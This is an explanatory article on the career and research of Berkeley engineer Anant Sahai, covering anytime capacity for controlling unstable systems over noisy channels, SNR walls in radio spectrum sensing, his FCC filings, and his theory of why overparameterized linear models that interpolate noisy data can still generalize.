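# Anant Sahai: his career and research, from information theory to the theory of machine learning

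## Education, industry work and career at Berkeley

Anant Sahai is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He began in information theory, the mathematics of how much data an unreliable link can carry, and became known for work on controlling machines over such links and on sharing radio frequencies. Since about 2019 he has also studied machine learning, especially why a model with more adjustable parameters than training examples can still predict well. The page *Anant Sahai* on the bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 154 papers from 2000 to 2025. Amit Sahai, the cryptographer at UCLA, is a different person.

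### Degrees and doctoral thesis

Sahai was an undergraduate at Berkeley from 1990 to 1994 and a graduate student in MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems from 1994 to 2000, according to his biography at CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. He holds a bachelor's degree from Berkeley (1994) and a master's (1996) and doctorate (2001) from MIT. Sanjoy Mitter supervised his doctoral thesis, *Anytime Information Theory*, and Robert Gallager, John Tsitsiklis and Dave Forney sat on the committee.

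The thesis concerns data that must arrive in time over a noisy channel, which is any link that can damage what passes through it, such as a radio connection or a phone line. One of the simplest models is the erasure channel. Each use carries one bit, a 0 or a 1, and with a fixed probability (say one in four) the bit is lost and the receiver sees a blank. Sending every bit three times lowers the chance of losing it to 1 in 64 but cuts the rate to a third of a bit per use, and further repetition lowers the rate towards zero.

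Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that reliability does not have to slow communication that much. A sender can mix 700 message bits into a block of 1,000 coded bits so that the receiver can work out all 700 from almost any 700-odd coded bits that survive. On average 750 survive, and fewer than one block in a thousand fails. With 7,000 message bits in a block of 10,000, failure practically never happens. The same method works at any rate below three quarters of a bit per use, which is the capacity of this channel. In general, channel capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can get bits across a noisy channel with an error probability as small as one likes, if long delays are allowed.

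Sahai's thesis starts with the condition about delay. In a block code of this kind, the receiver may have to wait for most of the 10,000 coded bits before it can reliably decode the first message bit. This delay matters a great deal if the bits describe a machine that is tipping over and needs an immediate correction, though it hardly matters for a file download.

With feedback, the sender learns what the receiver got. On the erasure channel, the sender can then repeat each bit until it arrives instead of using a block code. This takes an average of 4/3 channel uses per bit, so the rate is again three quarters. Feedback does not raise the capacity, but it changes how certainty builds up over time. Once the sender starts on a bit, the chance that it is still missing is 1/4 after one try, 1/16 after two and about one in a million after ten. Sahai defined a second, stricter measure of a channel,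 called anytime capacity, based on guarantees of this kind, in which errors become exponentially rarer the longer the receiver waits.

He opened the thesis with the motto "A bit is a bit is a bit" and then showed that it does not always hold, because two streams with the same number of bits per second can place quite different requirements on the channel. Sahai credited joint work with Vivek Borkar for prompting him to reconsider the idea of capacity, and thanked his office-mate Sekhar Tatikonda, who was working on the information limits of control systems. Some years later, in his profile for the IEEE Information Theory Society, he said control interested him because its mathematical models are well understood, do not fit the classical notions of information theory, and show clearly why delay is important.

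### Weak GPS signals at Enuvis

In 2001 Sahai worked on theory and algorithms at Enuvis, a San Francisco startup trying to make GPS receivers work indoors and in dense city centres. The obstacle was a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the signal power divided by the noise power. Engineers usually give SNR in decibels (dB), as ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, and at −20 dB the signal has a hundredth of the noise power.

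GPS signals are faint even under an open sky. *COIN-GPS*, a later paper by Nirjon, Liu and colleagues on the same problem, puts the signal at ground level at about −125 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and the noise at about −111 dBm. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore −14 dB, meaning the noise is about 25 times stronger than the signal. Building materials weaken the signal by a further 10 to 100 times without reducing the noise, so the indoor SNR falls to between −24 and −34 dB. An amplifier doesn't help, because it magnifies the noise along with the signal.

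A receiver can detect satellites outdoors because it stores the pattern of their signals. Each satellite repeats its own code of 1,023 pulses every millisecond. The receiver slides a copy of that code along the noisy incoming signal, and at every offset multiplies the two together and adds up the products. When the copy lines up with the satellite's code, the sum peaks because the contributions from the signal all add, while those from the noise mostly cancel. This improves the SNR about a thousandfold, or 30 dB. Under an open sky, the SNR rises from −14 dB to +16 dB and the satellite stands out clearly. Deep in a building, it rises only from −34 dB to −4 dB, and the peak is lost in the noise.

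The receiver also has to repeat the sliding at perhaps 25 different frequencies, because satellites move fast enough to shift the frequency of their signals by up to 4.2 kHz. That makes roughly 25,000 combinations of offset and frequency for each satellite, so many that noise alone will produce a tall peak somewhere.

The natural remedy is to add up the signal for longer. Summing twenty repetitions of the code instead of one would gain another 13 dB. But the satellite transmits its data by flipping the sign of the code, and a sum that runs across a flip partly cancels itself. Receivers can get around this with more elaborate processing. According to Inside GNSS's *Collective Detection of Multi-GNSS Signals*, adding up the signal for much longer than the usual 20 milliseconds makes it possible to detect signals up to 100 times weaker than normal. Inside GNSS's *Coherent Integration Time Limits*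 explains why this has a limit indoors. Signals there reach the receiver by several reflected paths at once, and their strength and phase vary randomly as the receiver moves, so after a while the new part of the signal no longer lines up with the old. In his work on radio spectrum at Berkeley, Sahai again took up the question of whether listening for longer can always make up for a weak signal.

Reflections cause a second difficulty. A GPS receiver calculates distance from a signal's travel time, and a signal that bounces off a wall arrives late. An error of one microsecond in travel time produces an error of 300 metres in distance. In *System, method, apparatus and means for constructing building tomography and timing information*, a patent that goes back to a provisional application of October 2001, Mann and Sahai proposed measuring these delays and correcting for them. Comparing signals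 from an antenna with a clear view of the sky and another inside the building gives the delay for each position of each satellite. A server logs the results until it can predict the error when a satellite next passes through the same part of the sky. In another version, receivers on different floors and in different corners supply data for a three-dimensional model of the building's delays, which the server uses to help any GPS device inside.

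Sahai also co-wrote *Algorithms for GPS operation indoors and downtown* (Agarwal, Basch and colleagues, 2002), an overview of methods for handling both the weak signals and the reflections. Its fifteen authors included Tsitsiklis, from Sahai's thesis committee. In February 2003, after Sahai had left for Berkeley, the GPS company SiRF Technology agreed to buy Enuvis. Satellite Today's *SiRF To Acquire Wireless Location Technology Company* (2003) reported that SiRF wanted Enuvis's assisted GPS and also gained a high-sensitivity receiver that ran in software. In assisted GPS, a network sends the receiver some of the information it would otherwise have to extract from the satellite signal.

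### Posts, service and teaching at Berkeley

Sahai joined the Berkeley faculty in 2002 and has stayed there. His National Science Foundation (NSF) grants, listed with their abstracts on Academic Tree, show roughly how his interests changed. The first two, from 2002 and 2003, were group projects on short-range wireless networks and on making better use of radio spectrum. In 2007 he won a grant of his own, "Delay, Feedback, and Interaction", to work out what is wrong with the classical block-code treatment of delay. Another, from 2009, was for work on the electrical power a receiver uses for decoding, which Shannon's theory leaves out and which matters more as wireless links get shorter. Two grants from 2013 supported work on wireless links fast and reliable enough to run industrial machinery.

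He was treasurer of the IEEE Information Theory Society, the main professional body in that field, from 2007 to 2009. He is the faculty adviser to Berkeley's chapter of Eta Kappa Nu, an honour society for electrical and computer engineering students.

His present outside role is as a research partner in SpectrumX, an NSF-funded centre for radio spectrum research. In 2020–21 he was an investigator on a planning grant, led by the University of Notre Dame, for a national centre of this kind. SpectrumX encourages its members to contribute to public policy. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves in the United States, asked how new data and methods could show who is actually using which frequencies. Sahai and Abedi (2023) submitted comments in response, titled *Advancing Understanding of Non-Federal Spectrum Usage*. Ali Abedi was then a postdoctoral researcher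 at Berkeley.

UC Berkeley's *Course Staff* (2022) lists Sahai as the instructor of EECS 182, the university's course on deep neural networks, in autumn 2022. The published policies for the Fall 2025 edition do not name an instructor, so its rules on AI tools cannot be taken as Sahai's opinions. Under these rules, set out in UC Berkeley's *Policies*, homework does not count towards the grade and an in-person final exam counts for 60%. *Policies* compares having a chatbot do the homework to driving round the neighbourhood instead of going for a run. Students should solve the problems themselves before trying them on a chatbot, partly to deepen their own understanding and partly to see how language models behave.

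### Collaborators

Mitter, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, continued to publish with Sahai after the thesis, until at least 2017. Their main journal paper on anytime capacity is Sahai and Mitter (2006), *The Necessity and Sufficiency of Anytime Capacity for Stabilization*.

Sahai's doctoral students in his first decade at Berkeley included Rahul Tandra and Pulkit Grover. Tandra, who finished in 2009, worked with him on detecting faint radio signals. Grover, who finished in 2010, worked on the power needed for communication and on control systems whose parts signal to one another through their actions. Gireeja Ranade completed her doctorate under Sahai in 2014. She worked with him on control and on very reliable wireless links, and is now a professor.

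Sahai's machine learning work brought in a younger group. Vidya Muthukumar, who earned her doctorate at Berkeley and is now at Georgia Tech, wrote with Sahai about spectrum rights in 2017 before they turned to overparameterized models. Vignesh Subramanian was Sahai's doctoral student. Sahai chaired the committee for his dissertation, *When do machine learning models generalize well?* (2022), and Ranade and the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin were also members. David X. Wu co-wrote papers with Sahai about classification with many classes and about strong models that learn from weaker ones. Adhyyan Narang, a master's student of Sahai's until 2020, recalls on his website that Belkin and Daniel Hsu of Columbia University were also collaborators.

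No complete list of Sahai's doctoral students seems to exist. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Anant Sahai* lists five: Cheng Chang, Grover, Kristen Woyach, Ranade and Vasuki Narasimha Swamy. Academic Tree's page *Anant Sahai*, which relies on user entries, adds Tandra, Shridhar Mishra and Harikrishna Palaiyanur. Neither page lists Subramanian, who names Sahai as his adviser.

### Terms from machine learning

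A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers so that the formula's outputs match the known answers, or labels, for a set of examples. Training error is the model's error on those examples, and test error is its error on new ones. If a spam filter misclassifies 10 of the 1,000 emails it was trained on and 50 of the next 1,000 that arrive, its training error is 1% and its test error, which is the one that matters to its user, is 5%.

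In a linear model, the prediction is a weighted sum of measured quantities, called features. With two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the prediction is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. Suppose the true answer is always 2*x*₁, so the second feature is irrelevant, and the only training example has *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 and the label 2. The model is overparameterized because it has two weights but only one training example. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) or (5, −3). Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation.

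All of these solutions fit the data, so choosing between them requires another criterion. A common choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Here that is (1, 1), with a sum of 2, whereas the true rule (2, 0) has a sum of 4. On a new example with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the right answer is 2, but the model predicts 1. The model has zero training error but nonzero test error because half of its total weight is on a feature unrelated to the answer.

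Real labels also contain mistakes, and a model that interpolates reproduces all of them, which for a long time seemed reason enough to avoid interpolation. But with many more features, some varying far more than others, the same minimum-norm rule can predict new examples almost perfectly. Sahai's work in machine learning is largely about when this happens.

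## Controlling unstable systems over noisy channels, and sharing radio spectrum

Sahai's best-known results on control and on spectrum sharing are both about limits that the standard remedies do not remove. The standard remedy is more capacity in control and more listening time in spectrum sharing.

### Why capacity is not enough for control

The 2006 paper by Sahai and Mitter starts from about the simplest system that can run out of control. Its state is a single number *X*, such as how far a vehicle has drifted from its lane, and it changes from one time step to the next by the rule

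*X*(*t*+1) = λ*X*(*t*) + *U*(*t*) + *W*(*t*).

The growth factor λ is greater than 1, so an uncorrected error grows at every step. With λ = 1.5, an error of 1 grows to about 58 in ten steps. *U*(*t*) is the controller's correction, and *W*(*t*) is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value up to a fixed size. The controller cannot see *X*, so an observer measures it and sends messages over a channel. The controller chooses *U* based on whatever arrives.

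If the channel makes no errors, a very low rate is enough. Suppose λ = 1.5, the disturbance is at most ½ in either direction, and *X* lies between −2 and 2. The observer sends one bit, the sign of *X*. If *X* is positive, it lies between 0 and 2, and after one step of growth and disturbance it lies between −0.5 and 3.5. The controller subtracts 1.5, which brings *X* back to between −2 and 2, and they can repeat this indefinitely. In general, each step multiplies the controller's uncertainty by λ, and *R* bits divide it by 2^*R*, so the rate has to exceed log₂ λ, which is 0.58 bits per step in this example.

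A noisy channel therefore needs a capacity of at least log₂ λ, but Sahai and Mitter showed by example that even infinite capacity may not be enough. At each step, the channel in their example either delivers one real number exactly or loses it. Its capacity is infinite because a real number has endlessly many digits. The observer sends *X*, and whenever the number arrives, the controller cancels the state, leaving only the newest disturbance. But if the channel loses a fraction δ of the numbers, a run of *i* losses has probability δ^*i* and multiplies an old disturbance by λ^*i*.

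Whether the system counts as stable then depends on how heavily one penalizes rare, large errors. The usual measure is the η-th moment, the average of |*X*| raised to the power η, which gives more weight to extreme values as η increases. Runs of *i* losses add roughly (δλ^η)^*i* to this moment, so it stays finite only if δλ^η is less than 1. In Sahai and Mitter's example, δ is ½ and λ is 1.5. The product is 0.75 for the first moment, so the average size of the error stays bounded, but it is 1.125 for the second, so the average squared error grows without limit.

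The same condition applies to a channel that loses only a quarter of the numbers. The second moment stays bounded only for λ below 2, and the fourth only for λ below about 1.41. At λ = 1.8, ten losses in a row happen about once in a million tries and multiply an earlier disturbance by about 357. For a disturbance of size 1, such runs add about 0.12 to the second moment and about 15,000 to the fourth.

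Delay is only part of the explanation. A controller's wrong guess also affects the system's next state, and the error grows from there. Sahai and Mitter also consider a spectator who watches a system that someone else already keeps under control, through a channel that loses half the numbers. The spectator can guess zero whenever nothing arrives, and the average squared error stays bounded because a wrong guess has no effect on the system.

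### Anytime capacity and the stabilization theorem

Anytime capacity measures what the controller needs. The receiver estimates every message sent so far and revises all its estimates as more data arrive. A code has anytime reliability α if, for some constant *K* and every delay *d*, the probability of any error in messages at least *d* steps old is at most *K* · 2^(−α*d*). The anytime capacity at α is the highest rate at which some code can achieve this reliability. A single anytime code has to work at every delay, unlike a block code, which is designed for one chosen delay.

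Anytime capacity falls as the required reliability α rises. For the erasure channel that loses a quarter of its bits, whose ordinary capacity is 0.75, the anytime capacity with feedback is about 0.63 at α = 1 and 0.53 at α = 1.5, and it reaches zero at α = 2. No code can be more reliable than that, because the channel loses every bit for *d* steps with probability 1/4^*d*, or 2^(−2*d*).

Sahai and Mitter proved that keeping the η-th moment bounded requires an anytime capacity, with feedback, of at least log₂ λ at reliability η log₂ λ. Conversely, a controller can do this if the anytime capacity exceeds log₂ λ at some reliability above η log₂ λ. The required reliability grows with η because a mistake made *d* steps ago has since grown by a factor of λ^*d*, which the η-th moment raises to the power η. The mistake's probability therefore has to shrink faster than λ^(η*d*) grows.

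For channels that lose a quarter of what they carry, the theorem gives these upper limits on λ:

| Requirement | Each use carries a real number | Each use carries one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capacity above log₂ λ | no limit | 1.68 |
| First moment bounded | 4 | 1.60 |
| Second moment bounded | 2 | 1.51 |
| Fourth moment bounded | 1.41 | 1.35 |

To prove that the condition is necessary, Sahai and Mitter turn a working controller into a communication system. The sender simulates the unstable system and encodes a message in the disturbances. The sender learns the channel's output through feedback, so it can include the controller's corrections in the simulation. The receiver runs a copy of the controller on the same output and obtains the same corrections. Because the controller keeps the state small, these corrections must nearly cancel the accumulated disturbances, so the receiver can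 read the message from them. The system magnifies the effect of older bits more, so the receiver can misread an old bit only if the state is very large. A bounded η-th moment makes such states rare enough to guarantee the reliability in the theorem.

The proof in the other direction uses an imaginary copy of the system, which the observer controls over an error-free link, as in the one-bit example. The observer sends the imaginary corrections over the real channel with an anytime code. At every step the controller revises its estimates of all past corrections and moves the real system to where the imaginary one should be. If its only errors are in the last *d* corrections, the real state is off by at most a constant times λ^*d*. The code makes long-lasting errors rare enough to keep the system stable.

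This kind of stability still permits occasional huge errors. On a channel where any input can produce any output, the probability of a large state falls only as a power of its size, and all moments beyond some η are infinite whatever the controller does. Real motors also have a maximum force. Sahai and Mitter show that with a hard limit on *U*, the channel must be able to carry log₂ λ bits per step without error, which an erasure channel cannot do. The feedback assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the controller can signal back to the observer through small deliberate movements of the system. On some channels, such as those with Gaussian noise, a limit on average power and perfect feedback, anytime capacity equals ordinary capacity at every α.

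In Part II, Sahai and Mitter extend the theorem to systems with several state variables, where each unstable direction needs its own rate and reliability. In their example, two subsystems share a link that loses 40% of its bits, which gives it a capacity of 0.6 bits per step, and together they need 0.39. If all the bits wait in one queue, the link can carry only 0.38 bits per step reliably enough to keep the faster-growing subsystem's third moment bounded. A simple priority scheme stabilizes both subsystems.

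### Detecting faint signals, and the SNR wall

Licence holders do not use all their frequencies everywhere or all the time. A television channel with no local broadcaster, for example, leaves a gap that engineers call white space. A cognitive radio finds such idle frequencies and uses them without disturbing the licensed users.

The obvious method is to listen before transmitting, but the radio has to be far more sensitive than the receivers it might disturb. A television broadcast may reach a cognitive radio in a basement a hundred times weaker than it reaches the aerial on the roof next door. If the radio misses the broadcast and transmits, it can ruin the neighbour's picture. The 2008 rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore required white-space devices to detect television signals as weak as −114 dBm. Thermal noise in a US television channel is about −106 dBm, so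 even a perfect receiver would have an SNR of −8 dB at that level.

The simplest detector, an energy detector, measures the average power in the channel and compares it with the expected noise power. If the noise power is known exactly, the detector can detect any signal by listening long enough, because random fluctuations average out. A signal ten times fainter takes about a hundred times as long. In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (2008), Tandra and Sahai showed that listening longer is no longer enough to detect every signal once the noise power is even slightly uncertain, as it always is in practice.

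Suppose the nominal noise power is 100 units and the true value could be up to 1 dB higher or lower, so between 79 and 126. After listening for a very long time, the detector measures a total of 120. This could be noise alone, or noise of 79 plus a signal of 41. Listening longer would only confirm the total, not show which case is true. Only a total above 126 guarantees that a signal is present. To produce such a total even when the noise is at its lowest, the signal must exceed about 46 units.

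In general, let the true noise power lie between *N*/ρ and ρ*N*, where *N* is the nominal value and ρ is the uncertainty factor. A signal of power *P* is reliably detectable only if

*P* + *N*/ρ > ρ*N*, or *P*/*N* > ρ − 1/ρ = (ρ² − 1)/ρ.

The right-hand side is the SNR wall. For an uncertainty of 1 dB, ρ is 1.26 and the wall is 0.46, or about −3.3 dB. An energy detector with this uncertainty could not meet the FCC's requirement however long it ran. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 dB moves the wall to about −13 dB, and reaching −20 dB would require knowing the noise power to within about 0.02 dB.

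### Ways round the wall

A radio can detect a weaker signal if it knows something about that signal. Many broadcasters transmit a pilot, a steady tone that helps receivers synchronize. The pilot typically takes 1% to 10% of the transmitted power, according to *Spectrum Sensing Measurements of Pilot, Energy, and Collaborative Detection* by Cabric, Tkachenko and Brodersen. A detector can add up the pilot in step, much as a GPS receiver does with a satellite's code. With 10% of the power in the pilot and 1,000 samples added in step, the detector gains a factor of 100 and the 1 dB wall moves from −3.3 to −23.3 dB. The detector can also reduce its uncertainty about the noise by measuring it at neighbouring frequencies. A wall remains because reflections and movement eventually put the pilot out of step, and noise can differ between neighbouring frequencies. The pilot also uses power that the licence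 holder could have used to send data.

Radios that pool their measurements can each be less sensitive than a radio working alone, because they are unlikely to all be in basements. Pooling doesn't help much if one hill blocks the signal to all of them. It also doesn't eliminate uncertainty about the noise, and *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives SNR walls for cooperating radios as well.

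Regulators have mostly preferred databases. A device reports its location and receives a list of the frequencies it may use there, so it does not have to detect faint signals. In 2010 the FCC dropped the listening requirement for white-space devices that work this way. Sharing in the 3.5 GHz and 6 GHz bands now also relies on databases. New America's *Joint Comments Urging the FCC to Replace Current Sharing Framework* (2026) call for extending a similar system, already in use at 70, 80 and 90 GHz, to other high-frequency bands.

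But a database depends on accurate records, and a licence on file does not show whether anyone is transmitting. In *Comments from SpectrumX, the NSF Spectrum Innovation Center*, submitted in January 2024 to the agency that manages federal spectrum, Ghosh, Laneman and colleagues argued that truly dynamic sharing requires sensing on the ground. They considered sensing especially important where several unlicensed or lower-priority users share a band with one another.

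### Advice to the FCC

Sahai and Abedi also discussed sensing on the ground in comments they sent the FCC in October 2023. The commission had asked whether members of the public could help measure spectrum use with cheap sensors. Sahai and Abedi saw trust as the main obstacle. A volunteer's sensor may have a damaged cable or a wall in front of its antenna, and an operator who is paid for data may make some of it up.

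They proposed checking each sensor automatically using signals already in the air. Aircraft broadcast their positions unencrypted at least twice a second, and flight-tracking websites show which aircraft are nearby. If a sensor picks up aircraft to the west but misses those to the east, something is probably blocking its eastern view. In one 30-second test, a sensor received aircraft up to 270 km away in the open direction and few or none elsewhere. Weather satellites provide a second check, because each satellite's motion shifts its signal's frequency in a predictable way. On a Berkeley rooftop where hills hide almost half the horizon, Sahai and Abedi combined the two sources to map the sensor's field of view, and reported that the map was very accurate. Satellite signals can also help confirm that a sensor is where its owner says it is.

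The FCC had also asked how sensitive and precise sensors need to be. Sahai and Abedi cited the paper on SNR walls and answered that measuring "spectrum usage" makes rigorous sense only with a goal in mind. For instance, deciding whether a new transmitter would cause interference takes different information from estimating a band's economic value. Because passive listening reveals little about how much interference a receiver can tolerate, they supported having phones and other receivers report the interference they experience, with the time and approximate location. They said that standards and privacy still needed work. They also recommended logging "near misses", as other safety-critical fields do.

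Sahai also contributed to *Comments from SpectrumX, the NSF Spectrum Innovation Center* (Laneman, Ennis and colleagues, 2023), a joint filing in the same inquiry. The filing described a sensor that covers 100 MHz to 6 GHz and costs about $260 to build. The centre had sent fifteen to test users, including some at Berkeley. It also warned against using measurements from a few "representative" places to stand for others, since that could misjudge the needs of communities with poor access.

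SpectrumX's *Policy Comments and Congressional Testimonies* lists no later filing under Sahai's own name. He did not co-write the centre's January 2024 comments, and its next listed filing, in September 2025, was on broadband deployment.

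## Why models that fit their training data exactly can still predict well

Sahai and his co-authors presented their first results on this question at an information theory workshop in February 2019, and that September they completed the full paper, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. They credit the staff of two Berkeley courses, EECS16A and EECS16B, with partly inspiring the work. A summer programme on deep learning at the Simons Institute then led to the collaboration with Belkin and Hsu.

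The puzzle comes from neural networks. The best networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images, had at least 1.5 million parameters. Networks of that size can memorize random labels, yet they predict well when the labels are meaningful. Sahai and his co-authors studied the same puzzle in linear regression, which uses a linear model to predict a number.

### How extra features absorb noise and drain the signal

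Suppose there are ten training points, at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, and the true answer is 1 everywhere. The features are a constant and waves of different frequencies. The constant fits all ten labels. So does a wave that completes ten cycles between 0 and 1, because it reaches its peak value of 1 at every training point. Waves with 20 or 30 cycles fit too. Engineers call waves that agree at every training point aliases of one another.

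If the model has 1,010 features, the constant has 100 aliases. The minimum-norm interpolator gives the constant and each alias a weight of about 0.01, because the squared weights then add up to about 0.01, compared with 1 if the constant had all the weight. The curve reaches 1 at every training point, where all the waves peak. Almost everywhere else the waves cancel and the curve stays near zero, so most of the signal is lost.

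The model dilutes any noise in the labels in the same way, which helps. It still reproduces every noisy label, but on new points the noise adds only about 1% of its variance to the squared error. In general, the noise adds about σ²*n*/*d*, where σ² is its variance, *n* the number of training examples and *d* the number of features. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of features, no interpolating rule can beat this by more than a constant factor. Fitting noise is therefore harmless only if the features far outnumber the examples.

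To keep the signal, the model has to favour the right features from the start. If the constant feature is 30 times larger, it can do the same work with a much smaller weight, so the minimum-norm rule relies on it more. Two quantities describe the result. Survival (SU) is the learned coefficient of the true feature divided by its correct value. Contamination (CN) is the standard deviation of the error that all the other features add to a prediction on a new example. For a true feature scaled up by a factor *w*, with *m* aliases of ordinary size,

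SU = *w*²/(*w*² + *m*) and CN = √*m*/(*w*² + *m*).

With *w* = 30 and *m* = 100, survival is 900/1,000 = 0.9 and contamination is 10/1,000 = 0.01. The model can favour only a small number of features in this way, compared with the number of training examples, because each favoured feature also preserves any noise that resembles it at the training points.

Peter Bartlett and three co-authors developed a theory of the same effect at about the same time and called it benign overfitting. Muthukumar and colleagues say this theory gives necessary and sufficient conditions for Gaussian features, using two "effective ranks" that measure how the data's variance is spread over different directions. One is closely related to 1/SU and the other to contamination. Bartlett's group had the sharper theorem for Gaussian features, but the Fourier picture makes the mechanism easier to see. Early discussions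 with Bartlett helped inspire that picture.

A rule that uses as few features as possible has the opposite weakness. It can find a signal that depends on only a few features, but it concentrates the noise in about *n* features instead of spreading it over all *d*. With 10,000 times as many features as examples, ideal spreading leaves about 0.01% of the noise variance, while this kind of rule can leave almost 3%. Sahai and his co-authors combined the two approaches by estimating the signal with a few features and then spreading the remainder across all of them. They still called interpolation "practically always suboptimal" compared with methods that filter out the noise.

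### Why classification is easier than regression

In classification with two classes, only the sign of the prediction matters. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, used survival and contamination to show how much easier this makes the task. Their formulas assume Gaussian features, no noise, and a true answer that depends on one feature and has variance 1. If the true value for a new example is *U*, the model predicts SU · *U* + CN · *V*, where *V* is an independent Gaussian error of variance 1. It follows that

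squared error = (1 − SU)² + CN²

classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN).

The arctangent appears because the pair (*U*, *V*) is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, and the sign is wrong only when the pair points into one of two opposite wedges. The wedges are narrow when survival is much larger than contamination.

If the favoured feature from before has 8,100 aliases instead of 100, contamination stays at 0.01 but survival falls from 0.9 to 0.1. For Gaussian features with these values, the squared error rises from about 0.01 to 0.81, not much better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The share of wrong signs rises only from 0.4% to about 3%, because a true value of 1 becomes a prediction of about 0.1, which is far too small but almost certain to have the right sign. The sign is in doubt only when the true value is close to zero.

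To find out when this happens in general, they used a two-level feature model, a variant of the spiked covariance model, in which random data vary much more along a few directions than along all the others. Three exponents control how the model grows with the number of training examples *n*:

- There are *n*^*p* features in total, with *p* greater than 1.
- Of these, *n*^*r* are favoured, with *r* less than 1, and the true answer depends only on favoured features.
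- The favoured features together have a fraction *n*^(−*q*) of the total variance, so a larger *q* means less favouring.

Regression works if *q* < 1 − *r*, and classification works over a wider range, *q* < 1 − *r* + (*p* − 1)/2. One of their experiments used *p* = 1.5, *r* = 0.5 and *n* = 529, which gives 12,167 features, 23 of them favoured. The table shows the three regimes for these exponents. The errors are the limits as *n* grows, and the shares of variance correspond to the ranges of *q* at *n* = 529.

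| *q* | Variance in the 23 favoured features | Squared error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | More than 4.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.9% to 4.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.2% to 0.9% | 1 | Half |

In the middle regime, survival and contamination both shrink towards zero, but contamination shrinks faster. More features (a larger *p*) widen this regime because they spread the lost signal more thinly. Mislabelled examples do not move the boundaries. Flipping 10% of the training labels at random reduces survival by a fifth, which makes no difference in the limit.

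The paper also compares ways of training a classifier. Engineers often use a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by at least a fixed margin. The minimum-norm interpolator finds the smallest weights that put every example exactly at that margin. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that with enough features the two methods give the same solution. For 100 training examples, labels fixed in advance and features of equal variance, about 4,700 features are enough with a probability of at least 98%. The usual training objectives can therefore produce the same model, and whether that model counts as a success depends on how test error is measured.

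This result also casts doubt on the popular explanation that large classifiers work because extra parameters let them separate the classes by a wider margin. In simulations with 32 training examples, the margin grew with the number of features for two kinds of data, but test error fell for one and rose for the other. The standard upper bound on test error based on the margin was above 100% throughout, so it was uninformative.

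### Many classes

Larger data sets often have more classes as well as more examples. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022) therefore let the number of classes *k* grow as *n*^*t* in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*. They also say the need for the paper became clearer when they adapted the two earlier papers for Berkeley's machine learning course in autumn 2020.

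In their model, an example's class is determined by which of its first *k* features is largest. The classifier learns a separate score for each class, using labels that are 1 for examples of that class and 0 for all others, shifted to average about zero. It then picks the class with the highest score. Only about one example in *k* is positive for a given class, which lowers survival by a factor of *k*. Contamination falls by only √*k*, because it is a standard deviation and the total squared size of the labels falls by *k*. The ratio of survival to contamination therefore falls by √*k*, so with 100 classes, a ratio of 10 would drop to about 1. Collecting *k* times as many examples, with the same features and weights, makes up for the loss.

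Subramanian and colleagues proved that classification succeeds if the number of classes grows slowly enough, but they suspected that their limit was too low and conjectured a higher one. For *p* = 2.5, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, they proved success for *t* below 0.2 and conjectured it for *t* below 0.4. With 100,000 training examples, these limits correspond to 10 and 100 classes.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, first posted in 2023, proved the conjecture in full. The error tends to 0 if

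*t* < min{1 − *r*, *p* + 1 − 2 max(1, *q* + *r*)},

and to 1 if *t* is above this limit, where the classifier does hardly better than guessing at random. They compare this to a strong converse in information theory, a theorem that communication above a channel's capacity fails almost every time. An earlier paper of theirs had shown only that the error stays at or above one half, and only where regression fails.

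The *t* < 1 − *r* part of the limit keeps the number of weights that matter below the number of training examples. With *n*^*t* classes and *n*^*r* favoured features, the classifier has roughly *n*^(*t*+*r*) such weights. The other part of the limit keeps contamination from the unfavoured features low enough.

With many classes, classification is not always easier than regression. For *p* = 1.2, *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, regression works, but classification fails once the number of classes grows faster than *n*^0.2. Wu and Sahai found that non-interpolating classifiers can outperform the minimum-norm interpolator in part of the range where regression works.

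### The objection to Gaussian linear models

All of these theorems are about linear models, mostly with independent Gaussian features, while a neural network has many nonlinear layers and features that depend on one another. Sahai and his co-authors have acknowledged this from the start. In 2019 Muthukumar and colleagues wrote that the field was far from understanding overparameterization in deep networks, and that it was unclear how depth affects a network's ability to preserve signal and absorb noise. In the 2020 paper, Muthukumar and colleagues said they chose the two-level model to show the gap between classification and regression as cleanly as possible. They expected the gap to persist for independent non-Gaussian features that rarely take extreme values, but did not claim it for kernel methods, whose infinitely many features can depend on one another in complex ways. *Harmless interpolation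 in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) also points out that the strongest previous guarantees had assumed independent features.

Later work has answered part of the objection. Wu and Sahai cite several papers from 2022 and 2023 in which Gaussian models correctly predict what happens with features produced by nonlinear transformations, given enough underlying randomness. They also cite a proof by Chatterji and Long that deeper networks can absorb noise in a similar way.

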